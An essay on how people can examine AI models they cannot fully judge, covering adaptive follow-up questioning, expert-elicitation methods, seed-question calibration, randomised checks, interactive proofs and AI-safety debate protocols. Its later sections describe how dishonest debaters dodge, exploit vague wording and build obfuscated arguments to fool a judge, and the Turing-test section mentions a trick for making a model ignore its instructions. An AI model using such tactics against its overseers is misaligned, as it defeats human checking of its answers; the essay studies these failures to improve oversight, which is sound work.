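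Verifiable facts become scarce at specialist depth, where an examiner most needs help. If the program can't find a verifiable fact, it marks that line of questioning as failed. Only four of the 20 runs got past depth 9, so the results provide little evidence about specialist knowledge.

Sheppert did not compare follow-ups with prepared questions. A run that reaches depth 11 uses 330 questions, and nobody knows whether 330 prepared questions at the same levels would have separated the models just as well. One way to find out would be to give each model the follow-ups that another model's answers led to.

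The program also asks only about what the model mentions, so it can miss subjects the model leaves out. If the model recommends dabigatran without mentioning the kidneys, the next question may be about how the drug prevents clots. Sheppert thinks it is good for models to learn to stick to concepts they can support, because they would then mislead fewer users. But an examiner also wants to know about the subjects a model avoids.

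### Omissions and contradictions

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built an early interviewing system, *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER*, in which GPT-4o questioned six models. On factual science questions, GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference solution and asked about something the model had left out. When one model described the importance of the roots of unity (the solutions of zⁿ = 1) in general terms, GPT-4o asked it to work out the sixth roots.

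The models differed much more on these follow-ups than on their opening answers. Between 88% and 99% of the statements in the opening answers were correct, depending on the model, while accuracy on the follow-ups ranged from 52% to 92%. A model can keep an opening answer accurate by leaving out what it doesn't know, so the share of correct statements is a poor measure of how much it knows.

However, anyone with the reference solution could have prepared a question about every fact in it. The follow-ups only let the interviewer skip questions about facts the model had already given. Kim and colleagues did not measure how many questions this saved.

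They did run one comparison with an equal number of questions, on MT-Bench, a set of 80 tasks that each come with a prepared second question. Only 27 of the prepared questions depended on the first answer, compared with 54 when GPT-4o wrote the second questions as interviewer of another copy of GPT-4o. Prepared questions sometimes made no sense after a bad first answer. In one case, the prepared question was to revise the second of four headlines, but the model had replied with computer code instead of headlines.

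With the interviewer's questions, the weakest model's average score on the second question rose from 2.73 to 4.9 out of 10. The ranking of the six models stayed the same except that two neighbours swapped places. Kim and colleagues had no independent measure of the models' abilities, so the comparison can't show which version was more accurate. But with the interviewer's questions, a model didn't lose marks for failing to revise something it had never written.

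An interview and a set of separate questions can differ in cost even when the number of questions is the same. Kim and colleagues estimated that an interview costs 7.2 cents and a single automatically marked question about 1 cent. An examiner could therefore ask about seven separate questions for the price of one interview, but the researchers did not test which would teach her more.

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions instead of omissions. In one example, one guest at a charity dinner donates items for an auction and another hands out flyers about a cause. When asked who is giving, the model chooses the guest with the flyers. The program breaks the question and the model's explanation into short statements, looks for those about the same person or action, and turns them into yes-or-no questions. It also works out how the model would have to answer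 to be consistent. Here it asks whether donating items is giving, and a consistent model would have to say no.

Villa and colleagues had people rate follow-ups generated from 20 starting questions. Of the follow-ups from the best version of the program, 45.0% received the highest rating, compared with 38.3% of those a language model wrote unaided. The program failed to produce a complete question in 30% of cases, but an examiner can easily spot and discard these. Of the questions it completed, 64% received the highest rating, compared with 41% for the language model.

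A single explanation supported only a few good follow-up questions. Averaged over all versions of the program, 37.5% of questions got top marks when the program wrote one per explanation, 32.5% when it wrote two and 21.7% when it wrote three. That is about 0.38, 0.65 and 0.65 good questions per explanation, so asking for a third added nothing. Longer explanations generally led to better questions, so an examiner may get more from asking a model to explain itself at length than from pressing it on a one-line reply.

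Both methods produced follow-up questions, so this comparison doesn't show whether either would work better than prepared questions. The ratings also measured whether a question could reveal a contradiction, not how many it did reveal.

### Searching for weak spots

An examiner can also build on a model's answers outside a conversation, by using the results of one test to write the next. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) start with a model's results on an existing test. An examiner program reads the answers, and often the model's written reasoning, and identifies a possible weakness. It then writes new questions to test for that weakness and keeps the ones the model gets wrong. For example, the program found that o3-mini tended to accept a falsehood if the question repeated it.

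One of their experiments used the kind of check that the physician made on the stroke risks. Models forecast events whose outcomes nobody knew yet, and the program looked for forecasts that broke the rules of probability. Inconsistency scores were about twice as high on the new questions as on the original test. GPT-4o's score also depended on which model wrote the questions. It was 0.33 with Llama-3.1-70B and 0.62 with the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

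The program began with the ten least consistent examples from the original test and searched for more like them. Because its questions were not a fair sample of forecasting questions, the higher scores don't mean that the models were less competent than that test suggested. The program also discarded questions, so the two tests did not use equal resources. An examiner looking for faults may still prefer this method, but measuring how often a model goes wrong requires random questions.

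Brown and colleagues also tested whether the model's reasoning helped the examiner program write harder questions. It did on legal problems, but it generally made no difference on questions about common misconceptions or how polite a remark was. Reading a model's answers closely may therefore help mainly when the answer depends on several steps, any of which could be wrong.

### Follow-ups that supply the answer

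A follow-up can reveal to the model what the examiner is looking for, as the physician's leading question did. Kim and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. When a model got a mathematics problem wrong, the interviewer gave it a hint and let it try again. The interviewer was told not to give away the answer, but could still use a hint to identify which operation to do first.

After two rounds of hints, GPT-4o's accuracy on 500 problems rose from 44.4% to 63.6%, and the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math, a small specialised model, rose from 8.8% to 34.8%. The standard deviation of the six models' scores fell from 16.1 percentage points to 12.6, so the hints made the models harder to tell apart. A score after hints measures how well a model uses help, which matters to someone who will work with it. An examiner who wants to know what the model knew by itself needs the score from before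 the first hint, which Kim and colleagues report separately.

A false hint can reveal more, because a model that simply follows the examiner's lead will give a wrong answer. In *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025), an interviewer model asks the model being tested five questions about a concept such as natural selection. The first three ask for the central idea, a real example, and a detail that someone could check. The fourth describes the views of an expert who doesn't exist and asks the model to evaluate them. The fifth tests whether the model will elaborate on anything false that it has accepted.

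Baxi collected 1,800 answers from nine models on eight concepts, giving the models anything from a full reference text to no text. Accuracy varied 2.5 times as much on the question about the invented expert as on the opening question, so that question probably distinguishes better between models. But Baxi acknowledges that a model may go along with the invented expert out of politeness, and suggests repeating the test with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three language models marked the answers, and no person checked their marks.

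Baxi's main conclusion is that spotting fabrications is what makes a model robust, based on a correlation of −0.817 between accuracy on the trap and an overall index of robustness. The correlation is negative, so models that handled the trap better tended to get *lower* overall scores. This may be partly because the formula for the index divides by a measure of factual accuracy, so being accurate can lower a model's score. The trap is a useful kind of question, but the index is a poor guide to which model an examiner should trust.

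Baxi expects the trap to be more revealing after three ordinary questions, because by then the model has demonstrated knowledge of the subject. If so, follow-ups would have an advantage over single questions, but he did not test the trap on its own.

### Comparing models that got different questions

When each model's answers determine its next questions, models take different tests. A model might do worse because it knows less, or because its answers led to harder questions. Item response theory can't separate these explanations when only one model has answered a question, as often happens with a new follow-up. To keep the questions comparable, Sheppert takes them from the same kind of source at each depth. That helps, but two facts in the same encyclopaedia article can differ greatly in difficulty.

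Follow-ups along one line of questioning also concern related facts, so, like ten questions on atrial fibrillation, they provide less information than the same number of questions on unrelated facts. DepthCharge would have this problem when few lines remain, which is also when it asks about the most specialised material.

An examiner can make up for some of this by reusing good follow-ups. Brown and colleagues found that questions written to expose a strong model generally exposed weaker models too. A follow-up that reveals a gap in one model can therefore become a prepared question for the next. Once enough models have answered it, the examiner can estimate its difficulty.

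With one hour and twelve answers, the physician could ask every model the same six questions and use the other six to follow up on whatever looked wrong or incomplete. Only the shared questions would give her a fair comparison between models, and halving their number would widen her margin of error by about 40%. But the follow-ups would give her a better chance of finding out whether a model that left out the kidneys lacked the relevant information or had it and didn't include it.

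## What an examiner must know to ask good questions

The physician could follow up on dabigatran because she already knew that the kidneys clear it. The hospital's manager, who has no medical training, could ask the model as many questions as he liked, but he wouldn't notice that the answer left out the kidneys, and he couldn't tell whether the rest of it was true.

### Telling a doctor from an impostor

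Plato, in *Charmides* (translated by Lamb in 1927), has Socrates ask whether anybody but a doctor could tell a real doctor from a man who pretends to be one. Socrates is talking to Critias, who believes in a "science of science", a knowledge of knowledge itself that has no other subject. Critias expects anyone who has it to be able to find out what other people know. Socrates argues that they couldn't:

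1. Someone with only this general knowledge can tell, at most, that the doctor knows something. He can't tell what.
2. What sets medicine apart from other sciences is its subject, which is health and disease.
3. To test a doctor, the examiner must therefore take cases of health and disease, and find out whether what the doctor says about them is true and what he does is right.
4. Nobody can find out either of these without knowing medicine.
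5. So only a doctor can expose a false doctor.

Step 4 is the weak one because it holds only for an examiner who must judge each answer on its merits, immediately and without help, as the physician does when she asks follow-up questions. The manager doesn't need to know medicine to read out a question that a cardiologist wrote, compare the reply with an answer key, or see whether a patient got better.

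Socrates does leave a smaller role for general skill. He suggests that someone who has it will examine others more reliably on subjects he has learnt himself. On that view, training in test design would make a cardiologist a better examiner of cardiology but would not help the manager. With psychometrics, a non-expert can do slightly more than that, because a statistician who knows no cardiology can spot a faulty question from the pattern of models' answers. She still needs cardiologists to have got most of the answer keys in the question bank right.

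### Signs that a novice can read

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) takes up a modern form of Plato's problem, asking how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. The manager would face this choice if two models recommended different drugs. Goldman accepts that the layperson can't settle the matter from his own knowledge of the subject, so he looks for indirect evidence of which expert knows more. He finds five kinds: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree, what credentials they have, whether they have a stake in the answer, and how often they have been right before.

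Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that people do use these signs, but that using them well in a real dispute requires the expertise the novice lacks.

The manager could have the two models debate. If one rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more, even for a listener who can't check the points. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too. Levy expects prepared debaters to beat experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Language models produce fluent rebuttals on almost anything, so the manager would probably learn less from a debate between models than from one between people.

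Agreement is more useful, but only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' each believing it. In Goldman's analysis, their agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The second fraction is what Y adds. Say that each of two models endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and that the manager starts with even odds:

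| How the second model relates to the first | Second fraction | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| No second model | – | 80% |
| Independent | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 94% |
| Partly shares its errors | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 86% |
| Copies it | 1 / 1 = 1 | 80% |

The second model's agreement can be worthless as evidence even if it doesn't copy every answer. If it follows the first 40% of the time whether the first is right or wrong, the fraction is still 1. Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so the third row is the realistic one, and the manager can't know the 0.6 without a set of claims whose truth he already knows. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but disputes Goldman's formal argument and denies that the principle about independence holds in general.

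Relying on credentials means trusting the judgment of whoever awarded them. For a model, the nearest equivalent is a score on a medical examination, but a test that is adequate for people may not be adequate for models. Interests are easier for an outsider to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A manager might likewise discount a developer's report on its own model, but he would find it much harder to see a bias that a whole field shares.

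Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, and his explanation of how a novice can check them is the most useful part of the paper for an examiner. A novice who can't answer a question when the expert does may still be able to check the answer easily later. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If the expert keeps being right on questions with many possible answers, luck is unlikely to explain it. Once the novice has verified a few experts this way, those experts can vouch for others.

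The manager can use closed cases from his hospital's files instead of waiting for new results. He could remove the names and the final diagnosis from 100 of them, give the model what the doctors knew on the first day, and compare its diagnosis with the one that later tests confirmed. He would need no medical knowledge to write these questions and very little to mark the answers.

Levy's objection to track records limits what the manager could learn. If a mechanic changes your brake pads and the car stops well, you know that he can change brake pads, but you don't know that the old ones were worn out. Similarly, a hospital record shows that a patient recovered on one drug, but not whether she would have recovered sooner on another or on none. The manager can therefore check diagnoses but not most treatment advice. Levy's other examples are public disputes, such as the one over lockdowns, in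 which the two sides disagree about what counts as success. These examples are less relevant to closed cases, where a scan or a biopsy settled the matter.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In the 1970s, AI researchers built expert systems, programs that reason with rules taken from a human specialist, so they had to question experts on subjects they didn't know themselves. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests at a hospital in San Francisco. All of its diagnostic knowledge was in 55 rules. One rule concluded, with a strength of 0.9, that a patient's airway obstruction was emphysema if four conditions were met, including at least a mild obstruction and at least a mild defect in how gas passes into the blood.

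No textbook contained these rules. The specialist couldn't simply list them either, because an expert, in Feigenbaum's words, "knows more than he is aware of knowing". The engineers worked from cases instead:

1. They chose 100 patients who between them covered the range of lung diseases.
2. They turned what the specialist said about these patients into rules.
3. They ran the rules on more patients and showed him the results.
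4. He was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the gaps and wrong diagnoses, and his corrections became new rules.

The specialist gave less than 50 hours. On 150 new patients, the program's conclusions matched his in roughly 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the disease and how exact a match the team required.

Feigenbaum called the acquisition of knowledge a bottleneck because he had concluded that these programs' performance came mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from the method of inference. A better inference program would not have helped much. Each new subject needed its own rules, and the only source was a busy specialist who couldn't state them unprompted. In terms of AI testing, the main limit was the examiner's questions.

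But the PUFF engineers weren't lung specialists, and they still found questions that drew out what a specialist knew. They relied heavily on cases, because a wrong diagnosis showed them what to ask about next. They needed the specialist to tell them the diagnosis was wrong, though, and an examiner can't rely on a model to identify its own wrong answers.

Later researchers compared ways of questioning experts. Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, tried four of them on sixteen experts, eight in each of two subjects:

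- a structured interview
- protocol analysis, in which the expert thinks aloud while solving a problem
- card sorting, in which the expert sorts cards naming the things in the field into piles and explains the piles
- a laddered grid, which belongs to a family of techniques that Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues, in *Laddering*, describe as structured questioning to establish a hierarchy of concepts

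Thinking aloud was the least efficient method, though people commonly used it. The physician might take this as a reason to ask a model for specific distinctions before reading its reasoning on whole cases, but the experiment was on people and the advantage may not hold for models.

Burton and colleagues also put people who knew nothing about a subject through the same procedures, and these people produced plausible sets of knowledge using only common sense. This result supports Plato, because it shows that a good interviewing technique will produce an orderly body of statements whether or not the person interviewed knows the subject. An interviewer who is also ignorant may be unable to tell the difference. He could use the hundred closed cases to find out, because common sense is unlikely to get many of the diagnoses right.

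In another technique, the expert asks the questions. *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, by Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, included a form of "twenty questions" in a study of experts on lighting for factory inspection. The expert asks for information about a problem, and the interviewer infers the expert's rules from those requests. The physician could describe a patient with atrial fibrillation in one line and tell the model to ask for whatever it needs before it prescribes. If it never asks about the kidneys, she will see the omission without having given the model a hint. The manager could run the same test if a cardiologist gave him a list of the facts that matter.

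### Ten questions with known answers

Engineers who depend on expert judgment face a similar problem when they want to know, for example, how likely a volcano is to erupt. Nobody can check the experts' answers in time, so the engineers must decide whom to believe. Roger Cooke's classical model, from the late 1980s, has the experts also answer seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the analyst does or soon will.

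Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a study of food poisoning. The 48 experts estimated how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive. Each expert gave a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Their middle estimates averaged 533, but the correct answer was 200.

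The method scores each expert on two things. Calibration, or statistical accuracy, is how well the true answers fit the expert's stated uncertainty. With ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss about once. The chance of three or more misses is 7%, so three misses could be bad luck. Seven or more would happen about once in 110,000 times. (The full score also checks whether the truth falls above and below the middle estimates equally often.)

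Informativeness measures how narrow an expert's ranges are. An expert who put the number of positive samples between 1 and 11,000 would not miss, but the answer would be useless. Each expert's overall score is calibration multiplied by informativeness, and it determines how much weight the expert gets on the real questions. In the usual version, experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight at all.

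*Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) puts the usual number of seed questions at about ten. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* had between 7 and 17. Colson and Cooke report elsewhere that less than a third of the individual experts in studies from those years were statistically accurate, so an examiner should be cautious about basing an answer key on one expert's confident opinion.

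Scores on seed questions are useful only if they predict performance on the real ones. Researchers can rarely check this directly, since they ask experts only when nobody has the answers. Instead, they set the experts' weights using some of the seed questions and test the result on the rest. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for the test. Cooke and colleagues did this for 49 studies with 530 experts. In 42 of the studies, weighting the experts by their scores beat weighting them equally. The score-weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated (an average score of 0.43 against 0.54), but were informative enough to outweigh this.

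They also tested whether the experts' scores were just luck. If so, shuffling the answers among a panel's members should have left the best score and the spread of scores about the same. It didn't, and the probability of such a result by chance ranged from about one in a million to one in a trillion. About ten questions can therefore detect a lasting difference between experts.

Earlier attempts to validate the method had mixed results. One analysis found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and another pair of researchers reached opposite conclusions from two sets of studies. Colson and Cooke argue that those analyses were biased against weighting because they held back one question at a time. Cooke devised the method, so an independent check would be welcome. All these tests also use performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others.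 The analyst still needs an expert in the field to judge whether the seeds resemble the real questions.

The physician could easily use the method on a model, because her hospital has unpublished figures she can ask about. She might ask how many of last year's 400 patients on dabigatran came back with a serious bleed, and request a 90% range. Ten such questions would indicate whether she can trust the model's stated confidence, but not whether it checks kidney function before it prescribes. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the full method "fairly demanding", but much of that work goes into running panels of people.

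### Composing a question and recognising one

Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, separated the ability to write a good question from the ability to recognise one. They used a version of the game Battleship, in which a player locates hidden ships on a grid. People saw a partly uncovered board and could type any question with a short answer, such as how long the red ship was. The researchers then calculated each question's expected information gain.

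People asked a wide variety of useful questions, but rarely the best ones. They preferred the best questions when judging ones they had not written, so their difficulty was in thinking of them. GPT-4o had the opposite weakness when it played 20 Questions.

Choosing questions is also quicker than writing them. The reviewers of the Hong Kong medical questions spent about a quarter as long on each question as the writers did. But they weren't very good at recognising which questions would discriminate well, since only about half of the human-written ones they passed did so in the small trial that followed.

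Questions are unusually easy to judge in Battleship because every player knows the rules and can picture the boards that are still possible. To see why the physician's open question about dabigatran was better than the leading one, the manager would have to know that the drug is dangerous for patients with failing kidneys and guess how a model that hadn't learnt this would reply. Recognising a good question can require the same knowledge as composing one, even though it takes less time.

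According to Levy, judging between two competing answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, because the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about. If two models' answers both say that the choice of drug depends on the kidneys but give different cut-offs, the manager at least knows what to look up, though comparing the answers won't alert him to a point that both omit.

### Expert judges who were fooled

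Plato assumed that a doctor could expose someone pretending to be a doctor. The sociologist Harry Collins tested a similar assumption with what he calls the Imitation Game. A judge with a particular skill or experience puts written questions to two hidden people, one who shares it and one who only pretends to. In *Experiments with Interactional Expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) found that judges with normal colour vision generally couldn't pick out colour-blind people pretending to see colours, but judges with perfect pitch easily caught people pretending to have it.

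The judges in both games had the relevant experience, so their experience can't explain the difference. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, while most people have hardly ever heard anyone describe perfect pitch. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. When nine researchers in that field compared his written answers with a real physicist's, seven couldn't decide which were which, and two took Collins for the physicist.

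Collins did understand a good deal of the physics, so the judges weren't necessarily wrong about what he knew. Their mistake would have been to infer from his answers that he could do the physics. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so an examiner should expect them to be most convincing in conversation. A physician who wants to know whether a model can read a heart tracing should give it one to read, however well it talks about them.

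The choice of questions also matters in the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by text. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave interrogators five minutes to question a person and a model at the same time. When the model GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a particular persona, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. Many interrogators relied on small talk about the other party's day or opinions. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a model ignore its instructions.

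The interrogators chose their own strategies, so perhaps the better ones happened to prefer the tricks. Still, the result makes sense, because almost any answer to small talk could come from either a person or a model. Knowing how language models go wrong probably helped, and a cardiologist may know less about that than an engineer. Knowing the subject of the conversation would not have helped much. The test also measures only whether a model seems human, not what it can do.

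### What the manager can and cannot ask

The manager's lack of medical knowledge rules out some kinds of testing but hardly limits others. If he can compare one of the model's diagnoses with the hospital's records each minute, he can check 60 cases in an hour, while the physician can judge only twelve open answers. That makes him better placed to estimate how often the model diagnoses correctly. But he can't judge treatment advice, notice omissions or write follow-up questions, however much time he has.

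The hospital would therefore waste the physician's hour by having her mark diagnoses against the records, which the manager can do. He can also collect the unpublished figures for the seed questions. She could instead choose among draft questions, which is quicker than writing her own, and follow up on answers that look incomplete. Her knowledge limits both tasks too. If she has never come across a particular drug interaction, she is unlikely to ask about it, to recognize a draft question about it as the one that matters, or to notice when the model leaves it out.

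## Using AI systems to question and check other AI systems

The physician could use other models for some of her work, one to write the questions and another to look for mistakes in the answers. She would then need a reason to trust these models, which may contain more knowledge of cardiology than she has and may share the faults of the model being examined. Computer scientists have long studied how a weak checker can catch a strong solver's mistakes, and for some problems a few random questions are enough.

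### Twenty random checks

Suppose a computer multiplies two large tables of numbers (matrices) A and B, and gives the product as C. If each table has n rows and n columns, recomputing the product by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper check:

1. Pick a random column r of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
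3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two final columns differ, C is wrong.

Each round takes about 3n² multiplications. The columns always match if C is right, and they differ at least half the time if C is wrong. Twenty rounds with fresh random columns therefore have at most a 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) chance of missing an error.

For a small case, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), multiplying it by B and then by A gives (22, 50), while multiplying it by C gives (22, 51), so the error shows. The error also shows if r is (1, 1), but it stays hidden for the other two of the four possible columns, (1, 0) and (0, 0), because the wrong number is multiplied by zero.

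With a thousand rows and columns, twenty rounds of Freivalds's check take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and they work even if only one of the million numbers in C is wrong. Recomputing numbers picked at random would take 950,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding that one. Freivalds's check needs much less work because each round combines about half the columns of C into a single result. The physician has no equivalent check, because there is no single cardiology question that the model will get wrong whenever it is wrong about any patient.

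Freivalds's check tests one answer. Program checking tests a program's answer by asking the same program related questions and seeing whether the answers fit together. For some problems, the examiner can even get a reliable answer out of an unreliable program. Say a program multiplies numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime, and that it goes wrong on 1% of pairs. The examiner needs the product of x and y, and fears that this pair is one of the bad ones. She picks random numbers r and s and uses the identity

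xy = (x + r)(y + s) − (x + r)s − r(y + s) + rs

Each of the four products on the right involves a random pair, so the program has at most a 4% chance of getting at least one of them wrong, whatever x and y are. She can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

This removes the problem of rare triggers, which would take tens of thousands of random questions to find. A fault on one special pair does no harm if the program never receives that pair. But the method works only when the examiner can rebuild the answer to any question from the answers to random ones. She can do that for multiplication, but she can't work out one patient's treatment from the treatments of four random patients.

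### Questioning a solver nobody trusts

In an interactive proof, a weak checker puts partly random questions to a powerful solver that may be lying. In the standard illustration, a colour-blind person holds two balls that a friend says are different colours. He hides them behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether he did. A friend who can see a difference is always right, but one who can't is right only half the time, so would pass twenty rounds about once in a million attempts.

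The hospital manager could do the same with two heart tracings that a model says show different rhythms. In each of twenty separate conversations, he would show the model one of the two, chosen by coin flip. If the model consistently gives the two tracings different labels, it can tell them apart. He still wouldn't know whether the labels were correct, or whether the model was going by the heartbeat or by a smudge on the paper.

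Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) recount in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a checker with limited time can verify any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if running it would take exponentially long. However, the task must have a mathematically precise definition. If some steps depend on human judgment, which nobody can write down as a formula, the main theorems about interactive proofs are false.

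People also make mistakes when they check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as the checker and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If a check misses half of all false claims and the person carries out one check in ten wrongly, a false claim survives a round up to 60% of the time. At that rate, it survives twenty rounds about once in 27,000 times, compared with about once in a million if the person made no mistakes. This calculation assumes that the person's mistakes are independent, but a physician who misunderstands a drug will make the same mistake in every round.

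### Debate

When human judgment is part of the task, a checker can regain some of this power by setting two solvers against each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. An examiner could use the same procedure to assess an answer:

1. A model answers a question and supports the answer with several separate claims.
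2. Another model, the critic, objects to a claim.
3. The answering model either concedes or defends the claim with more detailed ones.
4. They continue until the dispute comes down to a point small enough for the judge to check.
5. The judge rules on that point alone, and the ruling decides the debate.

For example, a model recommends dabigatran and a critic objects that the dose is too high. The answering model replies that the dose is right for normal kidneys, and the critic replies that this patient's are not normal. The dispute is now about the result of one blood test, which even the manager can look up.

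In theory, if both sides in a debate between AI systems argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle the same large class of problems that interactive proofs cover. In an early test on handwritten digits, a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image improved from 59.4% to 88.9% accuracy when two programs competed to choose the pixels.

Debates between people went less well. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates from 2019 in which people argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The early debates didn't work reliably, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak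 parts of the argument.

Stricter rules about which claim to discuss next helped with the dodging, but dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording, saying they had meant something else whenever an opponent attacked a claim. Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made a claim. The copy doesn't know what happened later in the debate, so a dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting its own copies. The researchers could only imitate this with people, but it is easy with a language model, because the examiner can delete the later messages and ask again. The physician could use this method without holding a debate.

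### How little the judge has to check

Cross-examination can greatly reduce the judge's work. In doubly-efficient debate, a protocol proposed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, a model writes out every step of its work, the critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the work is. An honest model also needs little more computation than solving the problem requires, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

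Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation made of s elementary steps, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. The logarithm covers the location of the disputed step, and the other three bits are the step's claimed result and its two inputs. A million steps take about 23 bits and a billion take about 33. But this analysis gives both debaters unlimited power, so the critic always finds the mistake if there is one.

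The count also grows when human judges disagree. The 2023 paper gives the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A model leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would call it flawed. If the critic objects, the examiner polls raters and checks whether the share is close enough to three-quarters. The number of raters doesn't depend on the length of the review, but with the constants printed in the protocol, one disputed step takes about 20 million judgments. That figure assumes a favourable case, where an error in the raters' probabilities changes the probability of the conclusion by no more than the same amount. Tighter constants are probably possible. The theorem describes how the number of judgments grows, and an examiner shouldn't use it to estimate how many a real check would need.

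### Mistakes that neither debater can find

All of this assumes that the critic can point to the mistake. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* why it may be unable to. Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test proves that it has prime factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

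- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor above X.
- Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that one of the first two claims is false but can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and almost every piece the judge looks at will indeed contain no factor. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

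They don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest argument looks so different from the dishonest one. Their physics puzzles worried them more, since they could build obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they were studying. To build one, a debater keeps adding supporting claims that sound reasonable and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough of these, the argument contains many false claims, and the debater doesn't know which they are. Honest arguments in physics were long too, and judges often needed to be 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

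Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. The lung specialist behind PUFF knew more than he could state, and a model that has learned from millions of examples may be in the same position. In that case, more questions won't help much, because both debaters have already told the judge everything they can put into checkable steps. Debate does not remove the model's opacity here, since the judge still can't get the knowledge that would settle the matter.

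Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover breaks its answer into claims. An estimator states how likely each claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until a person judges the last claim.

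Suppose an answer depends on ten claims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. When the prover picks one and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false. A prover that can't locate the false claim therefore gains nothing on average.

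The remedy works only for stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. When two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument in which each of 100 claims is essential, ρ is 100. An honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as ρ grows, and the protocol rejects a true answer that has no sufficiently stable argument, so an examiner using it would mark some correct answers as wrong.

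The estimator's work also grows with the number of claims per round. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. In July 2026 the researchers corrected an error that an earlier definition of stability had caused in the main theorem.

### Experiments with weaker judges

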